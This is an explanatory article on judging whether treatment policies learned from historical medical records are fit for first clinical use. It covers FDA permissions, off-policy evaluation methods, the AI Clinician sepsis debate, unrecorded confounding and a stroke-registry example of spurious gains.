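# Certifying AI Decision Policies Learned from Historical Data Before They Are Tried on People

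## What is being certified and which permission is at stake

A decision policy is a rule that uses the information available about a person to choose an action, such as a drug dose, a place in a queue, or release or detention before trial. Software can learn such a rule from records of past decisions before anyone has used it. Certifying the policy means judging that the evidence is good enough to allow its use. This is hard before the first use, when all the evidence comes from decisions that people made by other rules.

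Medicine has detailed regulations for that first use, and it also has a standard test case, sepsis. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that sepsis has become a recurring benchmark because it is treated in steps, the outcomes matter a great deal, and large collections of records exist.

### Dosing for sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Doctors first give intravenous fluids. If blood pressure stays too low, the patient is in septic shock and needs vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors traditionally aimed for a mean blood pressure above 65 mmHg, giving at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight and adding vasopressors if the shock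 persisted. They now doubt that one target suits everybody, and they still disagree about the balance between fluid and vasopressors. This disagreement helps anyone hoping to learn from patient records, because similar patients received different doses.

Most research on the problem uses the same set-up, which comes from a 2018 system called the AI Clinician. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes how researchers take each patient's record from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after and divide it into four-hour blocks. This gives at most 18 decisions per patient.

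The *state* is what the record holds about the patient at the start of a block, such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. The *action* is a pair of doses. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in the block, each at one of five levels including none, giving 25 possible actions. The *outcome*, which machine-learning researchers call the reward, is usually whether the patient is alive 90 days later. A quicker signal such as blood pressure would be easier to learn from, but Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defend the long horizon in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, arguing that treatments that improve short-term readings can worsen survival.

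A *policy*, written π, gives an action for every state. The doctors in the records followed one too, although nobody wrote it down: a mixture of protocol, habit and judgement, under which two doctors might dose the same patient differently. This is the *behaviour policy*. The *candidate policy* is the learned one that somebody now wants to use. The *value* of a policy is the average outcome if that policy made the decisions:

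V(π) = E[R], when π chooses every dose

Here E means "the average over patients", and R is 1 if a patient survives 90 days and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.78 means 78 patients in 100 would survive. We can find the value of the behaviour policy by counting survivors, but we can't do this for the candidate because nobody has yet used it to treat a patient.

*Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods by which software learns a policy from the outcomes of sequences of decisions. The software usually learns by trial and error, which here would mean experimenting with doses on critically ill people. *Offline* reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed set of records. The software in these systems has advanced considerably since 2018. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a language model proposes doses from the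 same 25 actions, and a second model picks among the proposals by their estimated long-term value. The reported gain over the doctors is 0.214 in estimated value, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. But the evidence is still an estimate from the records of patients whom doctors treated using their own judgment.

### Why accuracy on old records is not enough

*Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a predictor, which estimates "what will happen", from a policy, which selects "what should be done". The difference affects how each can be checked. If a model predicts which sepsis patients will die, every old record can be used to test it, because the record shows whether the patient died. But if a policy would have given a patient less fluid than the doctor did, the record shows only the result of the doctor's dose, not what would have happened with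 the smaller one.

A predictor also becomes part of a policy once someone acts on its output, and it can then do harm while remaining accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case from cancer care. A hospital wants to spare dying patients needless radiotherapy, so it decides to treat only those with the longest expected survival. Its model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding treatment from the patients who would have benefited from it.

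Some invented numbers show how this can escape notice. Suppose half the patients have slow tumours, and 70% of them survive six months whether treated or not. Of those with fast tumours, 50% survive with radiotherapy and 30% without. Average survival is 60% when the hospital treats everyone, and falls to 50% when the new rule withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours. Yet the usual measure of how well a model separates survivors from non-survivors (the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rises from about 0.60 to 0.70, because more of the patients with a poor prognosis now die. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the launch had gone well.

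Another common check, calibration, would detect a discrepancy here, because the model predicted 50% survival for fast tumours and the hospital now sees 30%. But poor calibration alone does not show whether a model did harm or good. A model that directs a good treatment to high-risk patients saves some of them, which also makes its predictions wrong. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes and so was useless for the decision. Their setting is deliberately simple, with one yes-or-no treatment, one yes-or-no patient feature and a past practice of treating everybody or nobody. This is enough to refute the general claim that accuracy on past data, even data from other hospitals, guarantees benefit, but it does not show how often real models fail in this way.

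Repeated decisions add a further difficulty because a policy partly creates its own patient population, unlike a predictor that meets a new one by moving to a new hospital. If the candidate policy gives less fluid in the first four hours, patients may enter the second block in conditions that are rare in the old records, so the next recommendation has less evidence behind it. Zhao therefore treats the distance between the candidate and behaviour policies as a sign of how much of the proposed treatment remains untested.

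The treatment a patient receives also usually differs from the software's output, because doctors can accept, adjust, delay or ignore its recommendations. A value calculated as if the candidate chose every dose describes a policy that an advisory product would never carry out in full, so certification should cover the software together with its users and its setting. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, takes a similar position in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), which treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ.

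### Permission to test, to market and to change

A company that wants to bring the sepsis policy into American hospitals as a medical device may need three separate permissions from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and people often confuse them.

An investigational device exemption (IDE) permits a study to test an unapproved device on people. If the device poses a significant risk, as software that doses patients in shock almost certainly does, the study needs approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board (a US research ethics committee). According to the FDA's *IDE Application*, the sponsor must show reason to believe that the benefits to participants and the knowledge gained outweigh the risks, that the study is scientifically sound, and that the device will be effective.

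"Reason to believe" is deliberately a lower standard than proof. Since 2012, a statute has barred the FDA from refusing a study merely because its results may not support later approval. The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations* (2017) explains this rule and accepts that early studies begin with more uncertainty and less evidence. The permission is correspondingly narrow, since the approval letter limits the number of patients and sites, and the FDA forbids the sponsor to promote or commercialise the device in the meantime.

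Permission to market lets the company sell the product for a stated intended use, outside the limits of a study. The FDA can grant this permission to a device that has never been through a trial. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker argues that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Only a small percentage of these notifications need clinical data, according to FDA's *Investigational Device Exemptions (IDEs) for CBER-Regulated Products*.

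The permission to change matters more for learned policies than for most products, because their makers will want to retrain them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how to get this permission in advance. The company's marketing submission includes a plan that sets out the intended modifications, how they will be developed and validated, and their likely impact. If the agency authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission each time. For the sepsis policy, a plan might cover retraining on new records from the same kind of intensive-care unit. Reviewers would then approve a procedure for producing future policies as well as the current policy.

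The importance of a piece of evidence can vary greatly with the permission sought. For example, if a favourable estimate of the candidate's value from old records is offered before a trial, it belongs in the report of prior investigations, which must be thorough enough to justify the study and must include adverse findings. An error in the estimate then affects a limited number of monitored patients, and the trial may expose it. If the estimate is offered instead of a trial, it has to establish the benefit alone. An error then affects every patient who gets the product, and there may be no comparison group to reveal it.

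Komorowski and colleagues place their own work in the first category. They call their system "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses as a medical device, and say that it needs prospective testing before clinical use. Zhao says more generally that a retrospective score is a useful early result for finding promising patterns and discarding policies with poor support in the data. In Zhao's view, the mistake is to describe that score as clinical improvement.

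### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the kinds of evidence as a ladder with six rungs. The right-hand column below applies each one to sepsis.

| Rung | Question | Evidence for the sepsis policy |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Is the decision problem true to clinical practice? | Clinicians' reasons for accepting four-hour doses and 90-day survival as the terms of the problem; a check that a recorded dose was given and not merely ordered |
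| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Enough similar patients who received the candidate's doses; a search for unrecorded reasons behind past doses |
| Estimation | Does the candidate improve expected outcomes? | Several estimates of its value, with their uncertainty, against doctors and simple rules |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible change? | Results for subgroups, other definitions of the outcome and shifts in practice |
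| Prospective study | Does the policy help in real use? | Live running with hidden output, then controlled use on wards |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring of doses, overrides and deaths, with a way to withdraw the policy |

The higher rungs depend on the lower ones. A precise estimate on the third rung is worth little if the records fail on the second, because the calculation will return a number whether or not the records are adequate. The fourth rung can expose faults that the third misses. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that the standard scores measure how closely a policy imitates past doctors and cannot detect whether it follows clinical principles. It proposes testing this by altering patients' physiological data in controlled ways, guided by published sepsis guidelines.

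The ladder comes from one author's narrative review and sorts evidence without setting a pass mark for any rung. Zhao suggests that each study state the highest rung it has reached, which would at least keep simulation results from being mistaken for clinical ones. But a regulator deciding on first use needs to know how much evidence from the first four rungs is enough to proceed to the fifth. The fifth rung includes both silent trials, in which the policy runs on live cases with its output hidden, and later use, in which a recommendation can alter a dose. Patients are first exposed to the policy's decisions in that later use.

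### Authority to act and harm that cannot be undone

How much evidence a policy needs depends partly on what it is allowed to do. IMDRF distinguishes four degrees of autonomy. In sepsis treatment, a non-autonomous system shows a suggested dose to a doctor, who decides. A supervised system changes the infusion itself while a nurse watches and can stop it. A conditionally autonomous system might make small adjustments alone and call a doctor for large ones. A fully autonomous system runs the pump. With each increase in autonomy, fewer people can catch an error before it reaches the patient.

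Zhao argues that the required evidence should rise with the immediacy and irreversibility of the action. Risk is ordinarily defined as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Giving a policy more authority makes a bad recommendation more likely to become a bad dose. Irreversibility makes the harm more severe and removes the option of learning from mistakes without serious harm. If an app sends an unhelpful reminder to exercise, its makers can see the poor response and send a different one tomorrow. Excess fluid may damage organs before anyone recognises the error, and no later correction helps a patient who has died. To keep the risk at the same level, a regulator has to be surer of the policy beforehand. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices starts from a similar idea, that risk generally grows as software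 becomes more directive or autonomous and as errors become more serious.

Two complications keep this from being a simple sliding scale. A policy can have more autonomy in practice than it was formally given. If a tired doctor accepts every suggestion, the policy is effectively making the decisions. Choices that are reversible for each person can also do lasting harm in aggregate, as when a policy for allocating scarce care repeatedly passes over the same group.

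Waiting to try a new policy can also harm patients. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues begin their case for learning a policy with evidence that current dosing probably harms some patients. A candidate policy should therefore be compared with current treatment, which is far from safe. This is a good argument for starting a small, closely watched trial sooner, but a much weaker one for skipping the trial, since nobody yet knows whether the candidate would harm fewer patients or more.

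## Estimating a policy's results from past records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating a candidate policy's value from records that a different policy produced. To see why this is hard, suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records. At every decision, its clinicians gave a certain drug in 90% of cases, whatever the patient's condition. The candidate policy always withholds the drug, and the evaluator must use these records to estimate how many patients would survive under it.

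If each patient needed only one decision, this would be easy to answer. About 100 patients went without the drug, more or less at random, so their survival rate is a fair estimate. With two decisions per patient, only about 10 patients went without it both times, and with three decisions, only about one went without it every time.

### Reweighting the records

*Importance sampling* turns this matching into a general method. It gives each record an importance weight, which is how much more likely the candidate was than the clinicians to take the recorded actions:

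w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × … , with one ratio for each decision

Here π(a|s) is the candidate's probability of choosing action a in state s, and b(a|s) is the behaviour policy's. In the example, each withheld dose contributes a factor of 1/0.1 = 10 and each given dose a factor of 0/0.9 = 0, so a single given dose gives the whole record a weight of zero.

| Decisions per patient | Records that match throughout | Weight of each match |
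|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 100 | 10 |
| 2 | about 10 | 100 |
| 3 | about 1 | 1,000 |

*Ordinary* importance sampling multiplies each patient's outcome R by the weight and divides by the number of records, n:

V(IS) = (1/n) × Σ wR

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out over many datasets of the same kind, but a hospital has only one dataset. With three decisions, there is a 37% chance that no record matches, which makes the estimated survival rate zero. There is an 18% chance that exactly two records match, and if both patients lived, the estimate is 200%.

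*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead:

V(WIS) = Σ wR / Σ w

The result now stays between 0 and 100%, but the estimator is now biased. The bias shrinks as matching records accumulate. With one matching record, the estimate can only be 0 or 100%, so staying within the range does not make it reliable.

The *effective sample size* measures how much information is left after weighting:

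ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the example, the effective sample size equals the number of matching records: 100, 10 and 1. The formula is more useful when the weights are unequal. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) describes a common practice called softening, in which the analyst treats the candidate as following its own recommendation 99% of the time and doing something else 1% of the time. Every record then has some weight. But in the three-decision example, the effective sample size rises only from 1 to 1.06, because the one full match still has 97% of the total weight.

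Importance sampling requires *overlap*, meaning that clinicians must sometimes have taken every action that the candidate would take, in similar patients. The example satisfies this condition because clinicians withheld the drug 10% of the time, but the estimate still becomes useless after three decisions. If clinicians had always given the drug to patients with very low blood pressure, overlap would fail completely for those patients, and no number of extra records from the same hospital would help.

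Sepsis records contain up to 18 decisions. If clinicians chose the candidate policy's dose 90% of the time at each decision, about 15% of full-length records would match the policy throughout. At 70% agreement, about one in 600 would, and at 50%, about one in 262,000. Even modest disagreement at each step can therefore leave almost no evidence about the full course of treatment.

The method also needs b(a|s). Analysts estimate it by counting the choices made in each state or by training a model to predict them, and the errors multiply across decisions. If the true chance of withholding the drug is 10% and the model estimates 8%, each record that matches the policy on three decisions to withhold gets a weight of 1,953 instead of 1,000, which nearly doubles the ordinary estimate. The state must also include whatever influenced both the clinicians' choice and the outcome, a condition discussed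 in the next section.

### Modelling the outcomes

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids having to match whole records. It estimates a function Q(s, a), the expected outcome if a patient in state s receives action a now and the candidate makes every later decision. The analyst starts with Q equal to zero everywhere and calculates a target for each recorded step:

y = r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

Here r is any reward recorded at that step, s′ is the patient's next state and π(s′) is what the candidate would do there. The discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less, and makes later outcomes count for less. A regression then predicts y from the state and action, which gives a new Q, and the analyst repeats the process. The first round learns about final decisions, the next about the last two, and so on back to the start of treatment. The estimate is the average over patients' initial states:

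V(FQE) = (1/n) × Σ Q(s₁, π(s₁))

In the drug example, about 100 patients went without the drug at the first decision, 100 at the second and 100 at the third. They were mostly different patients, and FQE combines their records to estimate what happens to a patient who never gets the drug. This works only if the state captures everything in a patient's past that affects the future. If the drug lingers in the body and the state doesn't show it, FQE will wrongly count a patient who skipped only the third dose as one who never had any.

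A regression also estimates a value for every action, including actions that no clinician tried in that state. *DT²* (2026) acknowledges that FQE can be systematically biased for policies outside the data, but argues that the errors tend to cancel when one policy is compared with another. This is plausible for two candidates that depart from practice in similar ways, but less plausible when a candidate is compared with the clinicians, because their value comes straight from the records and has no similar error to offset the candidate's.

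Another approach is to build a model of how patients move between states and simulate the candidate policy in it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tried this with a sepsis policy in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, scoring survival as +100 and death as −100. Because they discounted later outcomes, a value of about 50 meant that nobody died. Their model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which implied no deaths and stays less than half as long.

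The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two approaches. It starts from a model's prediction and corrects it using the weighted records:

V(DR) = (1/n) × Σ over patients { V̂(s₁) + Σ over steps wₜ × [rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)] }, with later steps also discounted by γ

V̂(s) is the modelled value of a state under the candidate policy, and wₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t. The term in square brackets is the model's error at that step. Suppose there is one decision and the model predicts 70% survival without the drug, but 80 of the 100 untreated patients lived. The correction adds ten percentage points, which raises the estimate to 80%.

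The name refers to a guarantee that, with enough data and overlap, the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the estimated behaviour policy is right. Both may be wrong, however. In the drug example, the last correction after three decisions would also rest on about one patient, given a weight of 1,000.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

In October 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the study that made these issues prominent. They trained the AI Clinician on 17,083 admissions of patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. They grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states, counted how often each combination of doses led from one state to another, and calculated the policy with the best expected survival. To keep the policy close to known practice, they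 left out transitions that appeared fewer than five times. They repeated the process with 500 different groupings and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of its value.

The evaluation used weighted importance sampling with softening. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, the AI policy had a median value of 84.5 in the test hospitals, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave, which would have put patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones.

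The size of this gain should have been a warning. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough conversion from value to mortality that allows for discounting over a typical stay. With the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99 and stays of about 14 blocks, the clinicians' value of 56.9 converts to 17% mortality, close to the 16.4% of patients who actually died in hospital, while the AI policy's 84.5 converts to less than 2%. Either better dosing of two common treatments would prevent nearly all deaths from sepsis, or the estimate relied heavily on unrepresentative patients.

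A paper by Gottesman and colleagues had shown how the second could happen. Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team co-wrote the paper, which appeared five months before the AI Clinician's. It evaluated a separate sepsis policy, learned from the same database, on 3,855 test patients. On average, only 25 had received the recommended treatment throughout. Their records lasted 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always made the clinicians' most common choice matched only 167 patients. One weighted estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need neither drug.

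Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments. They advised readers of any such study to ask how many patients the evaluation had effectively used.

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) reported that in most of the AI Clinician's 500 models, giving no drugs at all had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment. They argued that importance sampling ignores patients whom the candidate policy would have treated differently, so a policy can score well by departing from the clinicians in the hardest cases, where many patients die despite good care.

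Komorowski and colleagues replied that the zero-drug estimate is misleading because it uses only the healthiest patients. They denied that their own policy had benefited in the same way, because a strong bias towards untreated patients would have led it to recommend nothing, and it recommends more vasopressor than the clinicians gave.

Both sides are partly right. The AI policy is clearly different from the zero-drug policy, and disagreeing with clinicians about very sick patients doesn't automatically help a candidate policy. If the states capture severity and a few of those patients did receive the candidate's treatment, they get large weights and represent the others. If none of them did, the weighted estimate is misleading because it averages over everybody else. To tell whether this happened to the AI Clinician, we would need to know its effective sample size and who the matching patients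 were. The reply instead gives a figure for single decisions, reporting that clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. But with 5% agreement at each decision, only one record in 8,000 would still match after three decisions.

The finding that mortality was lowest when doses matched is weaker still. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their learned policy, and got the same U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. A random policy and a policy of never treating gave similar curves. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will look good on this plot. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledge that their own plot averages the gap over each patient's stay, so someone who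 received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counts as a perfect match.

Jeter and colleagues' attempt to recreate the system was less convincing. They used 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, divided the records into one-hour blocks and wrote their own code after waiting months for the original. Their version left one patient untreated through hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably answered that one patient treated by a different model is little evidence about theirs. But they accepted that four-hour blocks are coarse. Blood pressure can collapse and recover within a block, so the record may seem to show a vasopressor given to a patient with normal pressure.

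The critics showed that the AI Clinician's estimated value was poor evidence that its doses were better, but they did not establish that the doses were harmful.

### Which estimators rank policies correctly

Developers usually have to choose among many candidate policies, so it matters whether an estimator at least ranks them correctly. Checking this requires the policies' true values, which only a simulator can supply. Tang and Wiens used a simple simulator of sepsis with five patient variables, eight combinations of treatments and up to 20 decisions. They trained 96 policies with different neural-network settings, then compared each estimator's ranking with the true one. In the rank correlations below, 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

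| Estimator | Rank correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 | Closest to the true values |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | Scores scattered over almost the whole possible range |
| Model of the environment | 0.66 | Nearly every policy scored close to zero |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 | Sometimes chose a much worse policy |

The doubly robust estimator came last despite its guarantee, behind both of the methods it combines. Tang and Wiens suggest limited data, randomness in the environment and errors in the fitted models as likely causes. The learning algorithm's own estimates of its policies' values were far worse than those of any of the estimators, with a correlation below 0.3.

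FQE is slow because it needs a new set of regressions for every policy. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using weighted importance sampling to shorten the list and FQE to choose among the policies that remain. Running FQE on a shortlist of 24 policies worked at least as well as running it on all 96. Every estimator usually ranked the best policy among its top five or ten, which supports using them to choose policies for further study.

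However, the test conditions were favorable. The main experiment used 10,000 simulated patients whose treatments were chosen at random, so every action had good overlap and no hidden factors influenced the choices. Real clinicians mostly choose from a few actions in each state. A correct ranking also doesn't show that the top-ranked policy is better than current care, since all 96 candidates could be worse.

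Later work has mostly supported the preference for FQE but has also shown that its estimates depend on the analyst's choices. In a large stroke registry, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) found an effective sample size of 0.21%, which ruled out importance sampling. It also found that values read directly from the learned policies were 5 to 131 times the FQE estimates. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) points out that FQE avoids the exponential growth in variance but adds settings of its own, such as the network design and learning rate. It proposes choosing among fitted Q functions by testing how closely each satisfies the equation that defines Q. This test can reveal a badly fitted function, but it can't supply outcomes for treatments that nobody received.

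Some researchers now check how well the records cover a policy's actions before comparing estimated values. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) keeps the 10% of policy versions that stay closest to the recorded states and actions, then picks the one with the highest FQE value. Others report several estimators together, as *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) does with four. Disagreement between estimators can reveal a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence because, as Zhao warns, the estimators share assumptions, and four methods that all rely on the same incomplete record can be wrong together. There is also no standard set of tests. Perera and colleagues found evaluation in healthcare largely inconsistent from study to study, which makes it hard to compare reported gains.

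### Learning policies that can be evaluated

Instead of seeking a better estimator, a developer can choose a policy that is easier to evaluate. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, build policies from the treatments that clinicians choose most often. They fit a decision tree that predicts treatment from the patient's state. Each branch ends in a group of patients whom clinicians tend to treat alike, and a doctor can read the rules that define the group. The candidate then uses only the k most common actions in that group:

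π(a|s) = b̂(a|s) / Z if a is among the k most common actions, and 0 otherwise

Here b̂ is the tree's estimate of the behaviour policy, and Z is the combined probability of the k actions. With k = 1, everyone in a group gets the most common treatment. A larger k keeps more of the existing variation and lets the clinician choose among the k treatments. In the drug example, the k = 1 policy would always give the drug, and after three decisions it would match 729 of the 1,000 records instead of one record.

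Matsson and colleagues tried this on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, covering up to 24 hours per patient. The table shows weighted importance sampling estimates, averaged over 50 random splits of the data, on the same scale from −100 to +100.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common action | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common actions | 75.1 | 629 |
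| Action with the best past outcome among those three | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Four policies from reinforcement learning | 67.3 to 89.3 | 1.7 to 19.3 |
| Random doses | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Without the table's last column, random doses would look like the best policy, apparently saving 99 patients in 100. The highest values come with the smallest effective sample sizes. Even choosing whichever of three common actions had the best past outcome reduces the effective sample size to about seven, although each action on its own is well represented in the records.

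The approach was more convincing in rheumatoid arthritis, where treatment decisions are months apart and patients often stay on the same drug. The most-common-action policy had an effective sample size of 406, compared with 3 to 7 for the reinforcement-learning policies. Its estimated benefit over current practice was 1.8 points per treatment stage on a standard index of disease activity, on which a score of 10 separates low from moderate activity.

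Following the majority can improve care if clinicians' decisions vary for poor reasons, such as habit or inexperience. It does harm if clinicians who depart from the majority have noticed something that the record omits. It also can't correct a mistake that most clinicians share. If the drug in the example were harmful, the policy with 729 matching records would give it to everyone, while the policy that would help patients would have one matching record.

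*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) argues that poor choices sometimes outnumber good ones in medical records, and that methods that stay close to the clinicians' choices then become too conservative. The paper's approach is to repeat records of the rarer treatments during training so that the software learns to consider them. This may well produce a better policy, but the copies add no new patients, and the policy is harder to evaluate because it is more willing to choose treatments that few patients in the records received.

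When certification depends heavily on the estimate, it is better for a policy to stay close to existing practice. Reviewers can investigate how an estimate based on an effective sample of 629 patients might be wrong, whereas one based on two patients is little more than an anecdote. But staying close to practice also limits how much a policy can improve results. The policy using the three most common sepsis treatments raises estimated survival only from about 85.8% to 87.6%. A conventional randomised trial would need nearly 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

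## How confounding and outcome choice mislead retrospective evaluation

The estimators described so far assume that the records contain every important reason for the doctors' decisions. The drug example was designed to meet this assumption, because its doctors withheld the drug more or less at random. Real doctors act on reasons that they don't always record. If an unrecorded reason also affects the outcome, it confounds the evaluation, and differences that existed between the patients before treatment look like effects of the treatment.

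### What the doctor saw and the database lacks

Statisticians call the missing assumption *sequential exchangeability*. At every decision t,

Aₜ ⟂ (outcomes under every possible course of treatment) | Hₜ

Here Aₜ is the dose given, Hₜ is everything recorded up to that point, and ⟂ means "is statistically independent of". Among patients with identical records so far, those who received a large dose must have had the same prospects, on average, as those who received a small one. In sepsis, this must hold for up to 18 consecutive decisions.

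In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) argue that records of human decisions almost always violate the assumption of no unobserved confounding. Clinicians form impressions by seeing and talking to patients, but few of these impressions are recorded. Emergency patients often have no earlier file at the hospital, so the database omits their other illnesses. Undiagnosed heart failure, for instance, can complicate sepsis and also delay its recognition, which delays antibiotics. An evaluator who sees only late antibiotics followed by death will overestimate the benefit of giving them early.

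Confounding can also make a helpful treatment look harmful. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half look worse to the doctor at the bedside. The doctor gives a drug to 80% of those who look worse and 20% of the others. The drug raises survival by five percentage points in both groups.

| Patients | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 500 who look worse | 400 patients, 55% survive | 100 patients, 50% survive |
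| 500 who look better | 100 patients, 95% survive | 400 patients, 90% survive |
| All 1,000, as recorded | 500 patients, 63% survive | 500 patients, 82% survive |

The evaluator has only the last row. A candidate policy that always withholds the drug appears to achieve 82% survival, against 72.5% under the doctors, but its true survival rate is 70%. It would cause 25 more deaths per 1,000 patients than the doctors' decisions while appearing to prevent 95. None of the warning signs from the previous section would appear, since overlap is excellent and the effective sample size is 500. Importance sampling, FQE and the doubly robust estimator would all give 82%, and a million more records would reduce the variance of that estimate without reducing its bias.

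A decision to withdraw care is another unrecorded reason for doctors' treatment choices. Doctors reduce vasopressors when a patient recovers, but also when they and the family decide that further treatment is futile. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* compares two sepsis policies by raising a patient's lactate alone, a sign of worsening shock. The policy with the slightly higher FQE score (65.3 against 63.4) perversely cut treatment by about 15%, while the other increased it by about 10%. The paper's explanation is that the first policy had learned from dying patients whose doctors were withdrawing care. This is plausible but unproven, because the data have no labels for such decisions and the standard sepsis dataset is meant to exclude palliative patients. The test also measures agreement with guidelines, so it can't show which policy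 would save more lives. But a reviewer would still want to know about the first policy's response to lactate, which can't be seen from its FQE score.

### A stroke policy whose benefit disappeared

The choice of outcome can also mislead an evaluator. Kihun Rhee's *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* uses a Korean stroke registry to show how an apparently strong result can depend on that choice. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients with ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. The policies chose among six treatment options, mostly combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The outcome was a disability score three months later, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The basic reward was minus the score divided by six, with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery.

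Rhee first tried five families of learning algorithms with the same reward, and none improved on the physicians. Rhee then used one algorithm, conservative Q-learning, and varied the reward. The study used 14 reward designs in all, and the table shows the six that matter most, with gains estimated by FQE.

| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month disability | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
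| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month disability, less the predicted score | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and deterioration, each less its prediction | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| One-year disability (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One-year disability, less the predicted score | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

The gains were tiny from the start. One point on the disability scale equals 0.167, so +0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point. A p-value of 0.0002 would still have made that gain look secure, and an evaluator who relied on the learned policies' own inflated values instead of FQE could have reported a large improvement.

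A separate model predicted each patient's later disability from 743 features that excluded treatment, and it explained 70% of the variation. Rhee then rewarded the policy only for the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Rhee reasons that three-month disability mostly reflects how bad the stroke was on arrival, so a link between severity and outcome can look like a benefit of treatment. Rhee calls this "reward-embedded confounding".

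That explanation seems incomplete. Both policies start with the same patients, so subtracting a prediction based on their condition at admission should lower both values equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. If the gap shrinks, there must be another cause. FQE may have adjusted badly for severity. The prediction model used 743 features and the policy's state only 421, so the subtraction may have corrected for factors that the state omitted. Each new reward also produced a newly trained policy, so the rows of the table don't all describe the same candidate. Whatever the cause, nobody should rely on a gain that disappears after a change that should not have affected it.

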